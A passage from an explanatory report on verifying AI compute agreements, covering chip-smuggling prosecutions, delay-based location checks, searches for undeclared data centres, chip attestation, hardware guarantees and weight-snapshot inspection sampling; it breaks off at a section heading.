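American prosecutors have described several ways people exploited this gap. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three defendants named companies in Thailand as the buyers of servers that were really going to China. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026).

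The largest case involves Super Micro, an American server maker. In March 2026, prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, an employee and an outside broker with conspiring to divert servers to China. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, puts the value of the servers at about $2.5 billion. On 8 December, a new indictment added a Chinese electronics executive and connected the case to Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore. Prosecutors allege that a Japanese front company bought more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed, some containing NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and the broker signed a plea agreement in September. Scribner (2026), in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*, reports that the employee and the executive are fugitives.

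The alleged scheme also defeated physical inspection. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that replica servers passed American inspections after the real ones had left for China. Counting servers would not have exposed the swap, because the number was correct. Inspectors would have had a better chance if they could have required a signed message from each chip, since an empty replica cannot produce a signature.

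If an eight-chip server costs about $400,000, $2.5 billion buys around 50,000 chips. That is about 0.25% of the world's stock, less than the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates. Yet at an H100's speed, those chips could do about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in four months, twice the American threshold. If the allegations are true, they would also help explain the traces of Blackwell hardware that Unemployment Labs found in the weights of recent Chinese models.

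On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions about this from two House committees for 11 hours in private. According to the Republican majority's summary, as described in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), Huang did not know or could not recall how many chips NVIDIA had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company, or why it had stopped selling to it. A registry would have contained the number of chips sold, and NVIDIA's own sales records should have too.

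Two days later, Huang gave the Senate Banking Committee a reason for stopping sales to Megaspeed. NVIDIA had inspected Megaspeed's data centres and got the impression that the company "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. By then, Megaspeed had already received the chips. NVIDIA blocked further sales in June 2025. The Commerce Department had asked for NVIDIA's records of sales to Megaspeed a month earlier, but NVIDIA says the department never sent the formal letter that would have required a licence for such sales.

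Huang also told the senators that he now believed computers containing NVIDIA's chips were being smuggled. *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that he thought the leak was probably at the "customer's customer's customer". In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he adds that no company can stop smuggling alone. Prosecutors have not accused NVIDIA of taking part, and the Justice Department has said it has no evidence that Huang broke the law. Huang's account is plausible but also convenient for a company that profits from each first sale. It is a strong argument for tracking chips beyond the first customer.

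### Checking location by signal delay

One way to follow a chip without visiting it is to measure how quickly it replies to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted server sends a message and gets the reply t milliseconds later, the signal has gone there and back, so

distance to the chip ≤ 150 × t kilometres

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip after 3 milliseconds. The chip must be within 450 kilometres of the server. It could be in Kuala Lumpur, roughly 300 kilometres away, but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. Timing replies to servers in other places would narrow down the location, since the chip must be in the area where the ranges of all the servers overlap.

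The measured time always makes the chip look farther away than it is, because light travels about a third slower in optical fibre than in a vacuum, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the chip needs time to prepare its reply. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from a nearby chip on a busy network.

The server also has to verify that the reply came from the right chip. It sends a new random number each time, and the chip signs it with a secret key that only that chip should hold. The server checks the signature against the public key in the registry. An old reply would not work because it would carry the wrong number. Passing messages on to a chip in another country would add delay. The check fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a computer in an approved location could then answer for a chip anywhere in the world. Scher and Thiergart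 consider this the main security problem.

In practice, this method can place a chip in a region but not in a particular building. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). By the formula above, an unexplained delay of a fifth of a millisecond would cause an error of that size. This is usually accurate enough to show whether a chip has left the country, which is what export controls need, but not whether it is still in the data centre its owner declared, since another data centre could be nearby.

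### NVIDIA's location requirement and the Chip Security Act

NVIDIA introduced a tool of this kind, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It uses readings from the servers and the delay in their communications to judge whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, NVIDIA said that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US to use the tool. These are cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did. The tool is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Its location records are meant for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. Reuters described the tool as new technology for stopping the illegal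 diversion of high-end chips.

NVIDIA says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, though Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked this. If these chips were all Blackwells, each a little more than twice as fast as an H100, they would make up only about 1% of Epoch's estimate of the world total. NVIDIA has not said when the requirement starts, which chips it covers or what happens to cloud companies that refuse.

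The tool also relies on signed reports that only Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips support, so it cannot provide the same assurance for H100s and other older chips already in use. Well-resourced adversaries might still be able to fake a location. A smuggler can also keep the chips offline. The tool would then at best show that they had stopped sending reports, and someone would have to look for them in person.

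Location checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, even if every location report is accurate. The Commerce Department has new rules on remote access to AI servers, aimed at Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. NVIDIA says it will apply the rules worldwide and supports legislation to give them a firmer legal basis.

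US law does not yet require chips to report their location. The Chip Security Act would require location verification on advanced chips, but Congress was still considering it at the end of November 2026. Until it passes, NVIDIA's requirement is a condition of sale, which the company can change or drop. If Congress does not pass the bill before the term ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

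## Finding data centres that were never declared

About 24,000 undeclared H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in four months, and checks on declared chips would not reveal it. A verifier therefore also has to search for undeclared data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that monitoring must cover any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

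1. Preventing escape: making sure that no monitored site does anything forbidden.
2. Preventing uncontrolled acquisition: making sure that every new chip goes to a monitored site.
3. Detecting hidden capacity: finding the existing chips that nobody monitors, and then monitoring or dismantling them.

As the compute needed for a violation falls, Koopmanschap and Barten expect monitoring known sites and tracking new chips to become more expensive but still work, because inspectors can deal with each chip individually. As a crude last resort, governments can also cut the power to a monitored site or halt production at the few factories that make AI chips. They can't cut the power to a site they haven't found, and smaller sites are harder to find, so the two expect detection to fail first. If tracking catches every new chip, though, the search for undeclared sites has to succeed only once, when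 the agreement begins.

### What can give a site away

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs large cooling equipment, usually outdoors. Commercial satellite images show details smaller than a metre, which is enough to identify that equipment. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, class satellite imaging as one of the "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that one country can use without another's consent. Infrared images can also suggest that a site is running, because a building full of busy chips may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. But Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images can distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, and warn that analysts may struggle to tell data centres from other industrial buildings. Sites found by satellite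 therefore need further investigation.

Aircraft and drones can photograph a building from the side and capture details a few centimetres across, which would settle some doubtful cases. But they need access to the airspace, and a state that is hiding a data centre can refuse it.

Electricity use is another clue, because a data centre draws about the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings. To see this pattern, a verifier needs the utility's records, which requires either the state's cooperation or spies. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have similarly flat demand. Koopmanschap and Barten note that US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some as large as 500 MW. A site with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

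Construction and purchasing also leave records. In a country with open records, anyone can read building permits and company filings. Elsewhere, customs data from exporting countries may be more useful to a verifier. If far more chips enter a country than its declared data centres could use, the rest must be somewhere else. Banks could also report unusual payments for AI hardware. Front companies weaken both kinds of evidence, as prosecutors say happened in the Megaspeed case.

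Data centres employ people who may know what the chips are doing. Wasil and colleagues suggest rewards and legal protection for those who report violations, but a determined state could stop its workers from contacting a verifier. Regular in-person interviews would help, if the state allowed them.

Intelligence agencies could intercept communications, but most of the traffic in an ordinary training run stays inside the building. Ground sensors can detect vibrations from cooling machinery, even if it is underground. Someone has to place them near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country. In 2026, IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute unilaterally. The agencies' current capabilities are secret, so public estimates may understate how much is detectable.

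### What public sources have found

Epoch AI has tried this kind of search by combining satellite images with building permits and other local legal documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. It uses free, low-resolution images to see when builders clear the land and finish the roofs, and sharper ones to identify the type of cooling and count the cooling units and their fans. It then uses a model to estimate the power available to the chips from the cooling equipment. For Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI estimates 237 MW and 199,000 H100-equivalents.

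By November 2025, the survey had located sites holding about 15% of the world's AI computing power, or about 3 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. Epoch looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources, so the other 85% is not necessarily hidden, and a government with legal powers and better images could find much more. Epoch's ownership data cover 78% of the total, so much more computing power can be traced to an owner than to a location.

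### How detection weakens with size

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how conspicuous sites of different sizes would be if nobody tried to hide them. The last column of this table adds the amount of 16-bit training each site could do in 120 days at 40% utilisation.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Chance of finding it | Training in 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Good | 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
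| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower | 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Very low | 4.1 × 10²³ FLOP |

The change in cooling equipment explains most of the drop. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW site fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside one that small stands out. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A 1 MW site uses the same kind of chiller as a supermarket or a medium-sized office. A 100 kW site fits inside a 12-metre container and uses air-conditioning units similar to those on 43% of American commercial buildings.

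Smaller data centres are also more numerous. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, few enough to investigate one by one. The same estimate gives 10,000 to 30,000 above 100 kW, and millions of ordinary American businesses use power in the same range. Yet even a 1 MW site could pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about ten months.

The evidence for the 10 MW limit comes mainly from a satellite-image classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Four sites are too few to show how well it detects small data centres. A classifier that could find a third of them would still miss all four about one time in five. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on a single analysis and that more effort might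 reveal smaller sites. They do not give the classifier's false-alarm rate, which matters a great deal in a real search. If it scanned a million buildings and wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have to rule out 10,000 buildings.

### When someone is trying to hide

All these limits assume an operator that isn't hiding anything. A cheating state could build underground, disguise a data centre as another energy-intensive business, or divide its chips among smaller sites. Each method hides some signals better than others, so a verifier is more likely to find a hidden data centre by combining several independent signals than by relying on satellites alone.

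Experts disagree about how large a hidden site could be. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, states that frontier-scale data centres cannot be hidden because they take up too much space and use too much power. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000. Their caution seems right, because a search may find nothing even when well-hidden sites exist.

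*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an extreme case, a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It finds that power and cooling would be manageable, and that satellites would be unlikely to detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs would be the main difficulty. Meta's training run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and common faults require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand.

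Construction would also be hard to hide. Only about 60 cable-laying ships exist, and they can be tracked by their transponders. Perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the power cables that such a site needs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would be more likely to cheat with an underground or disguised site on land.

### How much compute might be undeclared

Nobody has measured how much AI compute is undeclared, so estimates start from gaps in the records. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents that Epoch could not assign to a company, leaving on the order of a million untraced, or about 5% of the world total. They treat that as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

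The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, is more optimistic. It recommends a "Plan A" in which the US and China jointly control the supply of new chips and move existing ones into data centres that both can audit. Its main estimate is that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Most chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and the countries could trace the rest through sellers' customer records. That would leave 1.5% hidden, or 0.1% at the optimistic end of the project's 80% confidence interval.

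Of today's stock of chips, 1.5% is about 300,000 H100-equivalents and 0.1% is about 20,000. Even 20,000 could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in less than five months, so Plan A would not rule out a secret run of that size even in its best case. The plan relies on the secret project being slow. The AI Futures Project calculates that a state with 1.5% of the compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and wants the agreement to achieve its aims before then.

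Past smuggling suggests that 0.1% is very optimistic. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had taken between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world total. Indictments and investigative reporting account for nearly 300,000. The servers in the Super Micro case alone would exceed 0.1%.

The Chinese government may know where many of the smuggled chips are, and could declare them under an agreement. But smugglers have already evaded the kind of customer records that Plan A would use to trace chips outside the largest sites. Two cooperating governments would probably do better than American export officials have so far. Even if no other chips were missing, though, they would have to find about 29 of every 30 smuggled chips to reach 0.1%.

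That also assumes both governments want to find everything. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one participant pointed out that the American and Chinese governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders could. Under Plan A, each government would depend on the other's help to search the other's territory.

### Why smaller sites are starting to matter

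As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to train a model with a given level of ability. If training a dangerous model takes 24,000 hidden H100s, better algorithms that need a tenth of the compute would reduce that to 2,400, few enough to fit in a site that a satellite search would probably miss.

More efficient chips have a similar effect, because cooling equipment indicates a site's power and not its computing speed. Epoch projects that Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, nearly three times as much compute per megawatt as it has now. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, almost enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in four months.

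One of the main disputes about Plan A is how far this could go. One critic in the online discussion expects researchers to discover and publish an algorithm that makes superhuman AI possible on modest hardware, so that controlling large data centres would not be enough. Another participant replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute, so limiting compute would slow that progress too, but gave no source for the figure. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, countries that do not trust each other cannot make a reliable agreement, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

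A developer may be able to train a model across many small sites instead of one large one. Ordinary training needs very fast links between chips, but newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the changes, so a normal internet connection can be enough. Rahman simulated a developer that spreads a run over sites no larger than 16 H100-equivalents, the strictest registration limit in the proposals Rahman reviewed. Within two years, such a developer could pass 10²⁴ FLOP with $1.6 million of hardware, 10²⁵ with $31 million and 10²⁶ with $3.8 billion.

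Sites this small would escape both satellite searches and power monitoring, but spreading out the work is inefficient. Training past 10²⁵ FLOP this way costs about three times as much as doing it at one site. The 10²⁶ run would need thousands of sites, and the model would be only about as good as one from a well-planned conventional run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. More sites also mean more landlords, suppliers and technicians who might notice something.

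These results come from a simulator that extrapolates from smaller experiments, and nobody has yet shown that the methods work at the frontier. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) found it unclear how far low-communication training could keep up with conventional training. Ansari warns that if low-communication training continues to scale, frontier runs could become harder to detect by physical means within a decade.

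Rahman's countermeasures therefore rely less on spotting buildings. They include chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowers, and registration rules that count a cluster's memory as well as its speed. Memory matters because it limits the size of the model a small site can train. Even so, an inspector who finds one small site may not be able to prove it is part of a larger run.

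## Signed reports from chips, activity logs and physical inspection

An inspector can count the chips in a data centre but cannot tell by looking whether they are training a frontier model or forecasting the weather. To learn what the chips have been doing, a verifier needs evidence from the chips themselves. Current data-centre chips can sign a statement about their own state, and researchers have proposed that chips also keep a log of their work for inspectors to read later. Both kinds of evidence are only as reliable as the chip's protection against tampering. The chip's owner has the best opportunity to tamper with it and is often the party under inspection.

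### How a chip identifies itself

Engineers call such a signed statement an attestation. The technology comes from cloud computing, where a hospital that rents a server, for example, may want proof that the cloud company can't read its patients' files. The server therefore runs the hospital's work in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. Attestation lets the hospital check remotely that the isolation is switched on.

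Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out how this happens on NVIDIA's H100. NVIDIA keeps much of the design secret, so they pieced it together from patents, the published parts of the driver, and messages they intercepted between the chip and its software. The process has five steps:

1. **A key set at manufacture.** NVIDIA burns a secret key into tiny fuses on each chip. Nobody can change it afterwards, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate that ties the matching public key to a genuine NVIDIA chip.
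2. **Measured start-up.** The chip starts from code fixed in the silicon. Each piece of firmware (the low-level software that controls the chip) must carry NVIDIA's signature before it can run. The chip hashes the firmware and mixes the result with its secret key to make a second key, the attestation key. Different firmware would produce a different attestation key.
3. **The challenge.** The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA server whether any of them has been revoked. As *EnclaveX* (2026) describes, it then sends the chip a new random number, just as in a location check.
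4. **The signed report.** The chip returns the random number with 64 records, which contain hashes of its firmware and settings, and signs everything with the attestation key.
5. **The check against the maker's records.** The verifier downloads NVIDIA's list of approved hashes for that firmware version and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

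If everything matches, the verifier knows that a genuine H100 with approved firmware answered the challenge, but not what work the chip is doing. The CPU can provide some of that information. It isolates a whole virtual machine and signs its own report on the software that the machine started with. From the two reports, the verifier can tell which software started and which GPU it was using.

### What today's chips can attest

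The CPU's signed report is nearly enough to check some claims. If the report covers the training program, that program can sign hashes of the data it read and the weights it produced. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call these records workload certificates and note that a limited open-source version already exists. A developer could use a certificate to prove that a particular model came from particular code and data.

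The developer still decides which runs to certify, and could train another model without certifying it. Baker and colleagues outline a stricter version in which the chip can only start with software that certifies everything the chip does. This would address the negative claim, but the software would have to recognise model weights and data disguised by a program, which is an unsolved problem.

Attesting total FLOP runs into the same difficulty. A training program can count its own operations, but enforcing a limit on compute requires counting everything the chip did. H100s already contain counters for operations, memory accesses and network traffic. Ansari considers them the cheapest basis for a compute meter but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because NVIDIA designed them for debugging and firmware can access them. NVIDIA also turns off much of the chip's profiling in confidential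 mode to avoid leaking customers' secrets, which makes the counters less useful to a regulator.

Attestation of a whole cluster has advanced more quickly. Gu and colleagues could test only one H100 at a time, because their system did not support confidential work across several. The newer Blackwell generation allows groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, ran a group of two on a B300 server, although a software fault kept them from running a workload on all eight. They found that a customer can check each GPU but not the software that sets up the links between GPUs or the routing tables that direct the traffic, both of which the server's operator still controls.

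NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes extending confidential computing to a full rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs and is in full production. The 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would still fill 228 of these racks. A verifier would have to combine the reports from all of them and then show that no other chips took part.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the speed of the same work with and without confidential computing on a server with eight B200 GPUs. Well-configured inference lost 1% to 3% of its speed, and training lost 10% to 13%, all of it from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. A 67-day training run would therefore take seven to ten days longer. The tests did not cover clusters of several servers, where more of the traffic would travel over the network.

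Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates the feasibility of 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI. The ratings most relevant here are:

| Mechanism | Feasibility |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Attestation on existing commercial chips | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research |
| Attestation that can withstand a state with physical access | Requires research and development |
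| Proof of what a workload did, from a trusted execution environment | Requires research and development |
| Counting FLOP on the chip | Requires research and development |
| Purpose-built guarantee hardware | Requires research and development |
| Training that starts only if several parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari considers only one of the six verification mechanisms, physical inspection, deployable now. Ansari's taxonomy is slightly out of date on clusters because it describes confidential computing as limited to single GPUs. But adding GPUs to a protected group does not make the protection stronger, so the lower ratings still seem right.

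### When the owner is the one who might cheat

Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated commercial trusted execution environments. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's system is not designed to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. That was a reasonable choice for cloud computing, where most customers mainly worry about software attacks and careless staff. But a developer that owns its chips, or a government that controls them, can take one to a laboratory and attack it for months.

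Ansari replies that, as with nuclear inspections, the protection only has to make cheating cost more than complying, or make it leave traces that an inspector can find. A company that wants to avoid reporting will mostly attack the software, and signed firmware already makes that difficult. A state can open up a chip and alter its circuits, but doing this to thousands of chips would be implausibly expensive. Most such attacks also damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide.

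Tamper evidence is useful only if inspectors look for it, but they do not have to examine every chip. Suppose a state has tampered with 24,000 of its million chips, about enough for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in four months. If inspectors examine 100 chips at random and always recognise the damage, they have about a 91% chance of finding at least one altered chip (1 − 0.976¹⁰⁰).

That argument works for attacks on one chip at a time, but a flaw in the shared design could let an owner falsify reports from every chip without opening any of them. Baker and colleagues point out that manufacturers usually cannot repair such flaws after the chips are made, and that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and related security technology. Chip security can evidently improve, since people used to break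 the start-up protection on iPhones routinely, but publicly known methods now work only on phones with software several years out of date. However, AI chip makers have commercial reasons to put speed and early release ahead of security.

Baker and colleagues therefore propose six largely independent layers of verification, only one of which is security features on the chip. Two others use monitors outside the chip, and the remaining three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. Anyone cheating would have to get past all six. They expect the technical layers to remain open to circumvention until there is much more research, so in the near term verification would depend a good deal on people.

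### Why a rival state may not trust the maker

Every step of the H100's attestation depends on NVIDIA, which sets the keys, signs the firmware, publishes the approved hashes and runs the server that revokes certificates. A European regulator checking a European company may accept this dependence.

Signed reports depend on trusting the chipmaker, which would be a serious problem for the United States and China. Chinese officials checking an American data centre would be relying on an American company's word that the chips were genuine and their firmware reported accurately. The US government could press that company to approve firmware that gave false reports, and every signature would still be valid. American officials would have the same worry about chips from Huawei. The state that buys the chips also has reason to be suspicious, since the maker could hide functions in them for spying or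 sabotage.

The secrecy of the design makes this worse. When Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers in confidential mode, 1,042 of them still returned values to the untrusted host. They could not tell what these registers did, because NVIDIA has not published the specifications. They also found that some information about commands travelled unencrypted, and reported their findings to NVIDIA. None of this suggests a deliberate backdoor, but a government would want positive evidence that there isn't one.

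An open design would help because anyone can examine it for backdoors. OpenTitan, a Google project, and Caliptra, from the Open Compute Project, are published designs for the part of a chip that holds its keys and checks its firmware. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) reports that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to build Caliptra into their chips. Someone must also check that the factory followed the published design. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning a sample of finished chips and comparing their physical layout with the design, though this method still needs research. They also think it may be possible to transfer the power to approve firmware from the chip's maker to the verifier.

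*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a way to identify a GPU without the maker's keys, using small differences in memory timing between chips. The method needs no special hardware, but it can only help show which chip responded and where it is, not whether the chip's logs are accurate.

### Hardware designed for verification

Because AI chips are hard to secure, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes verifying their work with a separate "guarantee processor", sealed with each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor would monitor everything entering or leaving the AI chip, along with some of the chip's internal state. It could then sign a statement about the work, such as the number of operations, and encrypt it so that only the intended recipient could read it. Breaking into the enclosure would erase the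 processor's keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

The guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip, and under the proposal, its design would ideally be open source so that rival states could examine it. But it would also be a single point of failure, and it might slow the AI chip down because all the chip's traffic would pass through it. Ansari found no published estimate of the slowdown.

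How long this would take depends largely on whether the hardware has to go inside new chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study commissioned by the British government research agency ARIA, considers both integrated and retrofitted versions. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, whereas features built into new chips could take up to eight years to develop and spread. In April 2026, Ansari still found no working prototype of the more ambitious designs, and strong physical protection alone could take several years.

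Offline licensing would go further by limiting what a chip can do. The chip would need a signed licence to run at full speed, and each licence would cover a fixed amount of work or time. In one scheme that Ansari describes, a GPU whose licence expires drops to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by paying for a licence. In another design, thousands of small security circuits across the chip would each check for a licence and disable part of the chip if there were none. Ten thousand of these circuits would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors, although Ansari doubts that circuits so small could resist well-equipped attackers.

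Like a chip count, licences would set an upper limit on compute. Suppose a regulator licenses each of a developer's 5,000 chips for 10²¹ FLOP, about a month's work for an H100 at 40% utilisation. If the locks hold and the developer has no other chips, it can do at most 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half the EU's threshold, before it needs new licences.

Whoever issues the licences can shut down data centres by refusing them, and few governments would give a rival that power. One answer is to require approval from several governments. Baker and colleagues suggest a milder arrangement, in which the country being checked issues its own licences from a small set of known chips and the verifier monitors what those chips send out. The verifier would know how much work had been licensed but could not stop it.

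### Weight snapshots

The chip would do much less under Shavit's proposal. It would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The Chinchilla in the paper's title is a language model from the AI company DeepMind.

A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece called a shard. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B, for example, take up 810 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the work, copy the shard to the owner's storage as a "weight snapshot" and hash it. The firmware would then save the hash in memory that nothing else could write to, or sign it and send it to a server that the verifier trusted. The verifier would see only the hash, not the weights.

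The snapshots have to be taken at random times because an owner who knew when the next one was due could briefly load a harmless model. The hash would also commit the owner to the exact numbers in the shard. There are millions or billions of these, and they depend on the data, settings and random starting values of the training run. The owner would have to produce a record of a run that led to those numbers, and the verifier could test that record by re-running parts of the training.

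The inspector would first check each sampled chip's serial number to make sure that it was the right chip and that the owner had not sold the original. The inspector would then read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. These checks could happen at the data centre, but an owner who did not want inspectors inside could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site.

Snapshots would also slow training, because the chips in a run work in step and may all have to wait when one pauses. If each chip took a snapshot every ten days on average, a run on 38,600 chips would have one about every 22 seconds. At the transfer speeds Yin and Wang measured on an H200, copying 80 gigabytes takes about a second and a half, or nearly eight seconds in confidential mode. If the whole run had to wait each time, it would lose about 6% of its time, or about a third in confidential mode.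 These are worst cases, since the weights fill only part of the memory, but Shavit thinks developers would accept a 1% overhead far more readily than a 20% one.

### How many chips to inspect

Shavit derives the number of chips that inspectors need to sample. The formula is easier to read in two parts:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

Here q is the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds a snapshot that would expose a forbidden run. The table defines the other symbols and gives values for checking roughly all the world's current AI chips, treated as H100s.

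| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Required probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Training limit | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| a | Most work one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| C | Number of chips from which inspectors choose | 20 million |
| T | Time the run takes to do H FLOP | 30 days |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
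| f | Average number of snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |

To do 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days, the cheating developer needs at least H / (a × T), or about 38,600 chips, which is one in every 518 of the world's chips. Each chip takes three snapshots in 30 days on average, but because they come at random, about 5% of chips will take none (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). Multiplying 1/518 by the remaining 0.95 gives q ≈ 0.00183, so about one chip in 546 holds the evidence.

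The chance that all s inspections miss is (1 − q)ˢ. To keep this at or below 10%, the verifier needs about 1,250 inspections. With a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer needs only a tenth as many chips, so the evidence is ten times rarer and the verifier needs about 12,500 inspections a month. The last factor in the formula, Tₘ / T, spreads the inspections across monitoring periods when a run lasts for several of them. It is 1 in this example.

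In a world with 20 million chips, inspectors would need to check only a small share each year. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. The 10²⁶ limit would then require about 15 inspectors and the 10²⁵ limit about 150, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. If the limit stays the same, the number of inspections grows in proportion to the world's total computing power.

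Checking one company is far easier. If it owns 100,000 chips, a run of this size would occupy more than a third of them, and five or six inspections a month would be enough. But several companies could each contribute a few thousand chips to a shared run, perhaps because their government told them to. Shavit therefore treats all owners as one, which is why the example uses the world's whole stock of chips.

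A developer also gains little by changing the number of chips. Using fewer chips for longer makes any one sample less likely to include them, but exposes them to more rounds of inspection. Shavit finds that stretching a run to 100 times its length reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%. Using more chips for less time leaves some without a snapshot, but Shavit proves that this cannot lower the overall chance of detection.

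### What the numbers assume

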